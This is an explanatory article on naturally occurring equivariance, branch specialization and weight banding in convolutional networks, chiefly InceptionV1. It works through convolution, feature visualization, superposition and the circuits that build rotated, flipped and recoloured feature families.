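# Naturally occurring equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding in convolutional networks

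## What is inside a trained convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network labels example images well. Trained networks show three patterns that nobody programmed. First, many of their features, the image properties that parts of the network respond to, come in rotated, flipped or recoloured copies with matching weights. Second, where the design splits a layer into parallel branches, features of one type tend to collect in one branch. Third, the weights in the last convolutional layers of many networks form horizontal stripes.

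Researchers at OpenAI named these patterns naturally occurring equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding in articles published between December 2020 and April 2021. Equivariance means that a change to the input, such as a rotation, changes the response in a predictable way. Most of the articles' examples come from InceptionV1, a network that a team largely from Google built in 2014 to classify photographs.

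### Convolution and pooling

A black-and-white image is a grid of brightness values. A convolution moves a much smaller grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the brightness value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map.

A 3x3 kernel with −1, 0, 1 in every row detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Suppose it is applied to a 6x6 image with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 in every row, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. Where the kernel covers only dark columns, the weighted sum is 0. Where it straddles the boundary, each of its rows contributes 1, so the sum is 3. Where it covers only bright columns, the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the sum is 0. The kernel fits in four positions across and four down, so the output is a 4x4 map with 0, 3, 3, 0 in every row.

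The same nine weights apply at every position, so if the edge moves one pixel to the left, the response also moves one place and each row of the map becomes 3, 3, 0, 0. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write the operation as a matrix. For a 3x3 kernel on a 4x4 image, the matrix links 16 inputs to 4 outputs. Of its 64 entries, 28 are zero and the other 36 repeat the nine kernel weights. A fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight to every output, would have 64 independent weights to learn.

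Without shared weights, a network has to learn the same edge detector again for each part of the image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the first layer of a fully connected network fills up with Gabor filters (small striped edge detectors) at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but not for copies at different orientations or in different colours.

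A colour image has three channels, which are grids of values for red, green and blue. Later layers have many more channels. Each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own kernel, and the layer adds the results over all input channels. A layer that turns two channels into three with 3x3 kernels therefore has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. A unit is one output channel together with the weights that produce it, and is often called a neuron in the literature. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative sums with zero. In the example, an edge with the bright side on the left would give −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Units in a second 3x3 layer depend on 5x5 patches of the image, and the patches keep growing with depth.

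Two settings control the size of a feature map. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between stops, and zero padding is a border of zeros around the input. For input width i, kernel width k, padding p and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The 6x6 image yields a 4x4 map without padding, a 6x6 map with one ring of zeros, and a 3x3 map with one ring and a stride of 2. Deep networks need the padding because the losses add up: ten layers of 5x5 kernels without it would shrink an image from 224 pixels across to 184. The zeros are not neutral, though. Where a bright region touches the left border, the edge kernel above gives the same response as it does to a real edge.

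Pooling summarizes a map instead of weighting it. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so a strong response that moves within its window leaves the output unchanged. Global average pooling replaces a channel's whole map with its mean. The maps with rows 0, 3, 3, 0 and 3, 3, 0, 0 both have a mean of 1.5, so later layers receive information about the presence of an edge but not its position.

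### The layout of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet. The network won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, including about a hundred dog breeds.

The input is a colour image of 224x224 pixels. It first passes through three ordinary convolutional layers. The first, conv2d0, has 64 units with 7x7 kernels and a stride of 2. The second, conv2d1, has 64 units with 1x1 kernels, which combine the channels at each position separately. The third, conv2d2, has 192 units with 3x3 kernels. Max pooling after conv2d0 and again after conv2d2 reduces the grid to 28x28 positions.

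Then follow nine "Inception blocks", and each of them sends its input through four branches side by side:

- a 1x1 convolution;
- a 1x1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a 3x3 convolution;
- a 1x1 reduction, then a 5x5 convolution;
- 3x3 max pooling, then a 1x1 convolution.

The block concatenates the four outputs, stacking their channels into one list, which the next block takes as input. Within a block, however, no branch has access to what the others compute. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) defines a branch by this temporary isolation.

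Researchers call the blocks mixed3a to mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. The digit indicates the group, and the letter indicates the block's position within it. Max pooling separates the groups. A suffix identifies a single branch, as in mixed3a_5x5. Szegedy and colleagues give the following widths.

| Block | Grid | 1x1 | 3x3 | 5x5 | Pooling | Units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28x28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
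| mixed3b | 28x28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14x14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14x14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14x14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14x14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14x14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7x7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7x7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

The 5x5 branch holds at most a fifth of the units in any block. The first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, have 1,056 units in total, few enough for people to look at every one. At the end of the network, global average pooling reduces the 1,024 maps of mixed5b to 1,024 numbers, and a final linear layer converts these into scores for the 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues report that replacing fully connected layers with average pooling raised accuracy by about 0.6%.

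The designers used branches to build a deep, wide network within a limit of about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image. They mixed kernel sizes because they expected some visual patterns to need larger patches than others. The 1x1 reductions limit the computation the large kernels require. In mixed3a, a direct 5x5 convolution from 192 input channels to 32 units would take 153,600 weights, but reducing the input to 16 channels first lowers the total to 15,872. The design doesn't specify which features belong in which branch, so this is determined during training.

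### How researchers study a unit

Researchers at first know a unit in the middle of the network only by its layer and number, such as unit 143 of mixed4a. They have three main ways to find out what it responds to.

Feature visualization builds an image that excites the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints on the image, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Possible constraints include penalizing fine-grained patterns, or randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image by small amounts before each step so that only patterns robust to these changes survive.

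The other obvious approach is to search the training photographs for those that excite the unit most. These are natural images, but they contain more than what caused the response, and they are often full of something else that tends to appear with it. A synthesized image avoids this problem because everything in it is there because it raised the response, but it may show only part of what the unit detects. For example, the visualization of unit 143 has eyes and downward curves, and suggests the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. The photographs supported this, as one of them showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

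The weights are the third kind of evidence. If the features in two neighbouring layers are known, the kernel between two units can be interpreted. A positive weight at some position means that the earlier feature excites the later unit when present there, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a 5x5 grid of these weights between an early curve detector and a later one in *Zoom In*, and the positive weights lie along a curve. For branches with a 1x1 reduction, they display the product of the two sets of weights, which is an approximation because it leaves out the ReLU between them. A unit has one grid for every input channel, often hundreds in total. *Visualizing Weights* describes how to compress these into a few groups of channels with matrix factorization, so that the spatial pattern fits in one small coloured picture.

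*Zoom In* presents seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors of mixed3b. Besides the methods above, these include artificial drawings of curves, rotated photographs, the way later layers use the units, and a hand-written set of weights that reproduces much of their behaviour. The paper still does not rule out that some rare, unrelated stimulus also excites these units. Most units in the network have been studied far less.

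### Features, circuits and superposition

*Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the values its units take for a given image. A direction is a weighted combination of units or, in the simplest case, a single unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one circuit in InceptionV1 produces a car detector in the layer mixed4c. Wheels excite this unit when they are low in its field of view, and car windows excite it when they are high.

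Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations show whiskers and shiny bonnets, not a shape that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the kernel between them stands for 25 possible connections.

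The car circuit suggests where such units come from. In the layer after mixed4c, no unit detects cars cleanly, and the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Suppose, for example, that four units each respond to a different breed of dog. A dog raises the unit for its breed by 1, and a car raises all four by 1. A later unit adds the four values and subtracts 2. For a car it gets 4 − 2 = 2. For a dog of any one breed it gets 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the four units can represent five features. The scheme fails when three of the breeds appear together, because the later unit then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and responds weakly as if to a car. It is therefore useful only for features that seldom occur together. A layer with hundreds of units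 has room for many extra features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

If features are directions and not units, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a model for this purpose. It approximates the activations x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a fixed offset, the directions d are the same for all images, and the strengths f differ from image to image. Training pushes the sum to be accurate and, at the same time, nearly all of the strengths to be zero, so that each image uses only a few directions. Gorton (2024) applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, with eight times as many directions as units in mixed3a, or 2,048 for 256 units. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, worked on mixed4a to mixed4e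 with a variant that keeps only the k largest strengths. The researcher chooses the number of directions, so a count of the features that come out is not a count of the features in the network.

### From single units to larger patterns

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with invited commentary that began in March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. Its premise was that people can understand a network by examining its units and weights one at a time, much as biologists examine cells. The paper made three claims, which it called speculative: that networks consist of meaningful features, that the weights between features form meaningful circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal at the time, chiefly curve detectors and a few other simple features found in several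 architectures.

A year of this work produced detailed accounts of small pieces. Voss and colleagues compared it to an anatomy that had mostly studied "tiny little veins" and had not yet asked whether there was a heart. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) also name the small scale of circuits as one of the approach's major limitations. The group then looked for what it calls structural phenomena, which are patterns in features and circuits that are larger than any one circuit. Such patterns are easy to miss when looking at individual parts. No single weight in a layer with banded weights is unusual, and researchers can't tell from one colour detector whether branches are specialized without checking where the other colour detectors are.

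There was also a practical motive, since even the 1,056 units of the first five layers have too many connections for anyone to trace them all by hand. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues compare a set of transformed copies to a function that recurs in a program. Once a programmer has read the function carefully, they understand it wherever it occurs. Similarly, studying one copy carefully explains the others, except those that differ in some detail.

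## Which features come in rotated, flipped or recoloured copies?

Two units are copies of each other if some change to the image, such as a rotation, makes the second respond as the first did to the original image. The mathematical definition of equivariance, which uses groups, makes this precise.

### Groups, equivariance and invariance

A group is a set of actions in which doing any two in a row has the same result as one action in the set, and every action has an action in the set that undoes it. For example, the turns of a dial with ten evenly spaced positions form a group. Turning it three steps and then four is the same as turning it seven. Ten steps return it to the start, so seven steps followed by five are the same as two. The group also includes turning it zero steps, which does nothing. Mathematicians call this group Z₁₀, the numbers 0 to 9 with addition that wraps around to 0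 after 9.

A group can also be infinite, as with the shifts of an image by whole pixels. Shifting by n columns and m rows, then by p columns and q rows, is the same as shifting once by n + p columns and m + q rows.

Let x be an image, f the function that computes the responses of some units to it, and g a member of a group. Then f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and every x. On the left, g changes the image and f computes the responses to the changed image. On the right, f computes the responses to the original image and g then changes those responses. The dot stands for different operations on the two sides, because rotating a picture is not the same as rearranging a list of numbers. For this reason Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the two operations with separate symbols. They require both to follow the arithmetic of the group,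 so that if two rotations of the image add up to a third, the matching changes to the responses add up in the same way.

The definition would have little content if the second operation were unrestricted. If a layer responds differently to every image, g·f(x) can be defined as whatever response the changed image produces. The interesting cases are those where g changes the responses in a simple way, such as moving each number to another unit.

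Invariance is the special case where applying g to the input leaves the responses unchanged, so f(g·x) = f(x). Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful in general, because invariant features carry no information about whether they are in the right arrangement. For example, a later unit whose input indicates only that two eyes and a mouth are present cannot distinguish a face from a jumble of those parts.

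Convolution is equivariant to shifts by design. In the example of the previous section, moving an edge by one pixel moved the response by one place. The same holds for every kernel, and the proof is short. In one dimension, for an image I and a kernel w, the output at position p is

F(p) = Σ I(q) w(q − p),

summed over all positions q. If the image moves by t, position q holds I(q − t), and the output at p becomes Σ I(q − t) w(q − p). Writing r for q − t turns this into Σ I(r) w(r − (p − t)), which is F(p − t), the old output moved by t. The borders of the image disturb the equality, and so does a stride of 2, because a layer that computes only every second position cannot move its output by half a step.

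There is no such guarantee for rotations. A kernel that detects vertical edges does not respond when the edge is turned by 90 degrees. However, Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image and then applying a kernel gives the same result as applying the oppositely rotated kernel to the original image and then rotating the map. So if an ordinary network learns all the rotated versions of a kernel, the stack of maps they produce is equivariant, even though no single map is.

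A 3x3 kernel with −1, 0, 1 in every row responds to edges that are bright on the right. Turning it anticlockwise by one, two and three quarter turns gives kernels that respond to edges that are bright at the top, on the left and at the bottom. When centred on an edge that is bright on the right, the four kernels give sums of 3, 0, −3 and 0, which ReLU turns into 3, 0, 0, 0. Rotating the image a quarter turn anticlockwise brings the bright side to the top and shifts the 3 one place along the list, giving 0, 3, 0, 0.

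### Ten curve detectors

InceptionV1 learns many rotated versions of its features. The most studied examples are the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

Olah and colleagues fit them into the definition as follows. The function f gives a list of ten numbers, (curve₁(x), …, curve₁₀(x)), which are the responses of the ten units at one position in the image. The group is Z₁₀. One step rotates the image by 36 degrees around that position and, on the other side of the equation, passes each number on to the next unit. Suppose that some curve produces the responses

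5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

The same curve rotated by 36 degrees should then produce

1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

These values are invented, and Olah and colleagues claim only that the real units satisfy the equation approximately. The ten responses sum to 7 in both cases, so a later unit that added them would be invariant to these rotations.

A network can also be equivariant without having copies. For example, one unit might measure how steeply brightness rises from left to right and another how steeply it rises from bottom to top, both without a ReLU. After the image is rotated by 30 degrees, each new value is a fixed mixture of the two old ones, although neither unit is a 30-degree copy of the other. Cohen and Welling cite 2015 work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, learns representations that are equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation.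 That work used linear maps to relate whole representations to one another. Gorton (2024) points out in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* that this leaves open which features the network represents in this way. Finding out requires inspecting the features themselves.

### The families in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues collected examples from across the network. A type of transformation that is common in some layers is often rare in others.

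| Transformation | Examples | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, edges, hatch textures | Mainly the first five layers |
| Scale | Circles | Small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Hue | One colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation | One colour beside its opposite | Early layers |
| Reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |
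| Looser changes | Snout length, human or dog | No layer given |

How many rotated copies a feature can have depends on its own symmetry. A curve looks the same only after a full turn. A line looks the same after 180 degrees, and so does an edge if the unit detecting it ignores which side is brighter. The edge kernel above distinguishes the two sides, so it needs the full turn. Hatch textures repeat after 90 degrees. For a group of rotations, the number of distinct copies is the number of rotations divided by the number that leave the feature unchanged. With 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, there can be 16 curve detectors, 8 line detectors and 4 hatch detectors. A circle looks the same at every angle, so one invariant unit covers all 16 rotations.

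Gorton checked this difference between curve and line features in mixed3b, using a model trained on the layer's responses to 32 versions of each image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). The curve features the model found matched themselves only after a full 360-degree rotation, while a line feature also matched itself after 180 degrees.

The most surprising rotated family is in mixed3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units there that respond to fine patterns on one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth ones on the other. Photographs that excite them often show a sharp, textured object, such as a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. Because the two sides differ, rotating one of these detectors reproduces it only after a full turn, as with curve detectors.

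Copies at different scales are usually in different layers, because units in later layers depend on larger patches of the image. The smallest circle detector is in conv2d2, and larger ones are in mixed3a and mixed4a. These copies do not quite fit the definition of a family in *Zoom In*, which requires all members to be in one layer.

Hue is a colour's angle on the colour wheel, where opposite colours are 180 degrees apart. Recolouring an image here means shifting all its hues by the same angle. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. When the hues shift, a different unit in the family responds, while rotating the image has little effect. If each Inception block counts as one layer, these units occur as far up as mixed4b or mixed4c.

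### When hue and rotation interact

Colour contrast units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. The two variations are not independent. Label a unit (hue, orientation), where the orientation is the direction in which the named hue lies. A unit with red on the left and cyan on the right is then (red, left). Moving both colours halfway round the wheel puts cyan on the left and red on the right. Rotating the original pattern by 180 degrees gives the same result. In general,

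(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180).

Adding 180 degrees to the orientation on both sides gives (hue + 180, orientation + 180) = (hue, orientation), since a rotation by 360 degrees changes nothing. Every unit therefore has two labels, so the unit (red, left) is also (cyan, right).

Eight hues and eight orientations, both in steps of 45 degrees, give 8 × 8 = 64 labels but only 32 distinct units, because each unit has two labels. A hue of 180 degrees gives the same units as a hue of 0 degrees, with every orientation shifted by 180 degrees. To list each unit once, we can keep all eight orientations and only the first four hues, 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Olah and colleagues arrange the units of InceptionV1 in a chart of this kind, with orientation running through 360 degrees and hue through only 180.

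The rule for counting copies also gives 64 / 2 = 32. The group contains 64 combinations of a hue change and a rotation, and two of them leave a colour contrast unit unchanged: doing nothing, and rotating both the hue and the unit by 180 degrees. The number isn't halved for centre-surround units, because no rotation swaps the middle of a pattern with its surroundings, so green inside purple and purple inside green need separate units.

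### Mirror images and looser variations

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common. A plausible reason is that dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but are rarely upside down.

The group for flips has only two members, flipping and doing nothing, since a second flip undoes the first. Whether a flipped feature needs its own unit depends on its shape. The mirror image of a simple arc is the same arc at another angle, so a full set of rotated curve detectors already includes it. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so S-curve detectors come in flipped pairs. Other pairs respond to dog snouts that point left or right, or to a human on one side of an animal or the other.

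*Zoom In* describes how such a pair leads to invariance. Over three layers, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found this striking because the network could have reached a similar result more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Olah and colleagues also include pairs of units that they concede are not classical examples of equivariance but regard as essentially the same phenomenon. In some pairs, both units respond to the same type of dog head, one with a short snout and the other with a long one. In others, one unit responds to a human and the other to a dog, but the two are otherwise alike. In a network trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs, they also found units that vary with the camera's perspective.

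### Testing whether units are true copies

Similar visualizations are weak evidence that two units are copies, because a visualization mainly shows what excites a unit most. *Zoom In* describes a better test, which is to rotate photographs that excite one curve detector and record how the other detectors respond. As a photograph rotates, the first detector's response gradually falls and the response of the detector for the next orientation rises. Over a full rotation, every detector in the family responds in sequence.

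Rotating the input and checking which units respond can expose a mistaken interpretation. Unit 379 of mixed3b is a curve detector, although many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks. Its response depends closely on the curve's angle. Its sum before ReLU can be near zero for curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and is most negative for curves further away than that. A clock detector would probably keep responding as the clock turned, so another curve unit would have no reason to take over.

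Rotated photographs chosen for one unit can show that a second unit responds to the same feature, but they are unlikely to show that the second also responds to something unrelated, such as a type of fur. Researchers are less likely to miss such a response if they repeat the test with photographs chosen for each unit.

Artificial images give more control because researchers can leave out objects and backgrounds that might otherwise explain a detector's response. To test the high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. However, such images differ from the photographs the network normally processes, so the two versions of the test complement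 each other.

The same approach would work for other transformations, using mirrored photographs for flipped pairs and recoloured ones for hue families. But for most of the catalogue, Olah and colleagues show visualizations and weights without measuring responses to transformed images. The evidence that units are copies is therefore much stronger for curve and high-low frequency detectors than for others, such as detectors for snouts of different lengths.

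### Where the definition does not fit

Even good families do not satisfy the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) exactly. One reason is that they can have missing members, which Olah and colleagues call "holes". If curve₄ did not exist, the response of curve₃ would have no unit to move to when the image is rotated by one step. The curve detectors of mixed3b have gaps in the orientations they cover, but Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found combinations of units that respond to curves at several of the missing angles.

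A finite set of detectors can match only part of the group of scalings, because repeated enlargement never returns an image to its original size, whereas rotation returns it to the start after a full turn. Suppose a network has detectors for circles with radii of 10, 20 and 40 pixels. If the image doubles in size, a circle that activated the first detector will activate the second, and one that activated the second will activate the third. A circle that activated the third will have no matching detector.

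Copies can also be inexact. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which a researcher would miss by studying another member and assuming the rest were the same. The curve detectors are unevenly spaced too, so Z₁₀ is an idealization of them. To illustrate how curve detectors connect, Olah and colleagues select four that are 90 degrees apart, but ten evenly spaced units would differ only by multiples of 36 degrees, such as 72 and 108.

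Some rotated copies can only be approximate on a grid of pixels. A quarter turn or a mirror flip moves every pixel of a square grid exactly onto a pixel position, and the groups that Cohen and Welling build into their networks combine these transformations with shifts. A rotation by 36 degrees puts most pixels between grid points, so their new values have to be estimated. The weights of a 5x5 kernel have to be estimated in the same way.

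The looser families raise a more basic difficulty, because no simple operation on pixels turns a short-snouted dog into a long-snouted one, or a human into a dog. For a rotation, g·x is an image that anyone can compute, but for these families the left side of the equation has no clear meaning. A three-dimensional model could supply suitable pictures in some cases, and *Zoom In* mentions using one to show a dog's head from different angles. Without such pictures, it is partly a matter of judgement whether two units are variants of one feature or two related features. Matching weights, the subject of the next section, are a further criterion.

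### Evidence from other networks

Olah and colleagues report at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images. They do not list these models in the article or say what would have counted as a negative result, so the claim depends largely on their own inspection.

The published comparisons between networks concentrate on two families, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. *Zoom In* shows both in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as in InceptionV1. These networks differ considerably in design, so the two families are unlikely to be a peculiarity of InceptionV1. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, and report that each network's family covers all orientations. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places,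 they name only three candidates, for down-up, left-right and up-down.

In these comparisons, the researchers already knew the family and looked for its closest counterparts among many units. This kind of search can show that a family recurs, but not what share of a network's features belongs to families, and it would miss families that InceptionV1 lacks.

Two other studies provide some independent support. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, which compares network units with neurons in the visual cortex, notes that first-layer units often become selective for orientation and for the fineness of a pattern during training. *SEIS* (2026) introduces a score for how equivariant a whole layer is to transformations such as rotation and scaling. In ResNet-18, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-100, the score is about 0.95 in early layers and falls with depth,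 while a separate invariance score rises from about 0.11 to 0.34. This agrees with the decline of rotated copies after the early layers of InceptionV1, but a layer can score highly without containing any copies, as the two brightness units showed. Olah and colleagues' examples of flipped pairs and the looser variations come from InceptionV1 and, for camera perspective, from the network trained on Places365.

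## How do the weights produce and use these copies?

In InceptionV1, it is often easy to see from the weights why one unit responds to a rotated image as another did to the original. For example, the kernels leading into one curve detector look like those leading into another, rotated by the angle between the two detectors. Olah and colleagues regard the copies as a reflection of this deeper symmetry in the weights, and call a circuit that has it an equivariant circuit.

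"Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks" distinguishes three kinds of circuits. A family of copies can form from units that have no copies (invariant→equivariant), feed a unit that has none (equivariant→invariant), or feed another family (equivariant→equivariant). These labels depend on the transformation being considered. For example, a unit that responds to green at any angle is invariant to rotation, but not to a shift in hue.

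### From invariant to equivariant

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Their orientation has at least two possible sources, which are earlier units that are already oriented and an oriented arrangement of unoriented inputs. Schubert and colleagues examined the weights to find out which source the detectors use.

Unit 110 of mixed3a receives most of its strong weights from two groups of units in conv2d2. One group excites it on the left of the kernel and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The remaining detectors also have two such groups, in other spatial arrangements. The groups contain the same conv2d2 units for every detector, which surprised the researchers.

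To check that the groups were real, the researchers factorized the weights, which gave two weighted sets of channels, each with its own spatial pattern. In tests with artificial textures, one set responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and neither set's response depended much on the texture's angle. The inputs are therefore close to invariant under rotation, and the kernel supplies the orientation.

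In a simplified detector, the input F is 1 where the texture is fine and 0 elsewhere, and the input C is 1 where it is coarse and 0 elsewhere. F has a 3x3 kernel with 1, 0, −1 in every row, and C has one with −1, 0, 1. If the left half of the patch is fine and the right half is coarse, F and C contribute 3 each, so the sum is 6. Swapping the halves gives −6, which ReLU turns into 0. A fine texture across the whole patch gives 3 − 3 = 0, because F excites on one side as much as it inhibits on the other. Rotating both kernels a quarter turn anticlockwise produces a detector for fine texture at the bottom and coarse texture at the top. The real kernels share this detector's main property: the coarse set inhibits where the fine set excites, and the two patterns are almost symmetric.

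Schubert and colleagues found similar fine and coarse sets in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and they note that they recover them in models without a 1x1 reduction. This is evidence against the possible objection that the two clean sets are a product of the architecture. The detectors here sit behind a 1x1 reduction, which limits them to a small number of combinations of conv2d2 units, and the factorization looks for a very similar structure.

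One input, unit 181 of conv2d2, did not fit at first. It responds to a contrast between textures, so a high-low frequency detector could use its spatial structure directly. If it did, the kernel from unit 181 to unit 70 of mixed3a should have a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies. Instead, the weights follow the pattern of the fine set, perhaps because unit 181 responds more strongly to fine textures in general.

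Mirror-image copies are built the same way. In one pair of units, one responds to a human to the left of an animal and the other to a human to the right. In each unit, the weights from human detectors are excitatory on the human's side and inhibitory on the other, while the weights from other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. Flipping one unit's kernels horizontally gives the weights of its partner.

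### From equivariant to invariant

The reverse construction combines oriented units into a unit whose response doesn't depend on orientation. Olah and colleagues show several green-purple colour contrast units feeding two centre-surround units, one for green inside purple and one for purple inside green. On the right-hand edge of a green disc in a purple field, green lies to the left and purple to the right, while at the top edge green lies below and purple above. The unit for green inside purple has a positive weight for each contrast unit at the place where its boundary would be. When the disc and its surroundings rotate by a quarter turn, each contrast response moves to the next unit in the family and the next place in the kernel, where the weight is the same, so the sum doesn't change. The kernels here form a row, with many inputs and one output, whereas those of the high-low frequency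 detectors form a column, with one input and many outputs. Olah and colleagues describe the two as the same pattern transposed.

Sometimes the second step directly follows the first. Units for colour in general and units for black and white combine into oriented units, which respond to black and white on one side and colour on the other. These oriented units then feed unoriented units that respond to black and white in the centre and colour around it, or the reverse. The orientation lasts for only one stage of this path, although other later units can also use the oriented units.

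Shape detectors form in a similar way. Early line-like units combine into a small circle detector if the lines run along the rim, and into a detector for diverging lines if they point outwards. Curve detectors combine into larger circle detectors and into "evolute" detectors, named after a mathematical curve that for an ellipse is a four-pointed star with inward-bending sides. The pattern that combines small curve detectors into a small circle detector between conv2d2 and mixed3a reappears between mixed3b and mixed4a, where it combines large curve detectors into a large circle detector, so the circuits as well as the circles come in copies at different scales.

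A circle detector built like this is more selective than a unit that adds all curve responses wherever they occur. Both are invariant to rotation, but the second would also respond to the same arcs scattered at random. The circle detector responds only when the arcs roughly form a circle, because each curve detector has its own place in the kernel.

Some later units discard only part of the orientation. High-low frequency detectors feed mainly into the boundary detectors of mixed3b. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of that layer by the strength of their weights from the whole family, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of them, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries. Detectors for a change in texture across a vertical boundary excite it strongly whether the fine side is on the left or on the right, but its response still depends on the angle of the boundary. This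 suits a boundary detector, because an object can be sharper or blurrier than its background. Where high-low frequency detectors inhibit a later unit, they help it by marking regions that an object should fill without a break.

The dog-head circuit, with its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, is the most elaborate example. Olah and colleagues found that the pathways inhibit each other at every step, which sharpens the difference between the two directions and makes the circuit behave a little like an exclusive "or" when evidence for both appears at once. The intermediate units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre of the kernel in different directions, so the snouts converge on the same point. Parts of a head also influence the later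 detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways.

Weights show how a circuit could work, but a researcher has to change the network to find out how much it depends on that circuit. Olah reports in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right. This supports the interpretation of the pathways and suggests that the direct routes do not fully compensate for the loss of one pathway.

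### From equivariant to equivariant

When both layers contain families, neither the earlier nor the later unit alone determines the weight. It depends on how the two are related.

Hue is the simplest case because it has no spatial direction. Olah and colleagues looked at two successive sets of centre-surround units for different colours. An earlier unit excites the later unit with the same hue, inhibits those with slightly different hues, and has weights near zero to those with very different hues. The weight therefore depends on how far apart the two hues are on the colour wheel.

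When a unit for orange inhibits the unit for yellow but not the one for blue, it can make the response to a colour more precise. In an invented example, each layer has eight units spaced 45 degrees apart, and the weights between layers are 1 for equal hues, −0.5 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A colour that activates three neighbouring units at 0.5, 1 and 0.5 gives the middle unit in the next layer 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Each of its neighbours gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and everything further away is at or below zero, so a response spread over three units is narrowed to one. Inhibition between distant hues would add nothing here, because distant units are already inactive. In the real network, very different hues seem to inhibit each other in early layers. By later layers, the network has already separated those hues, and inhibition seems to be concentrated on similar ones.

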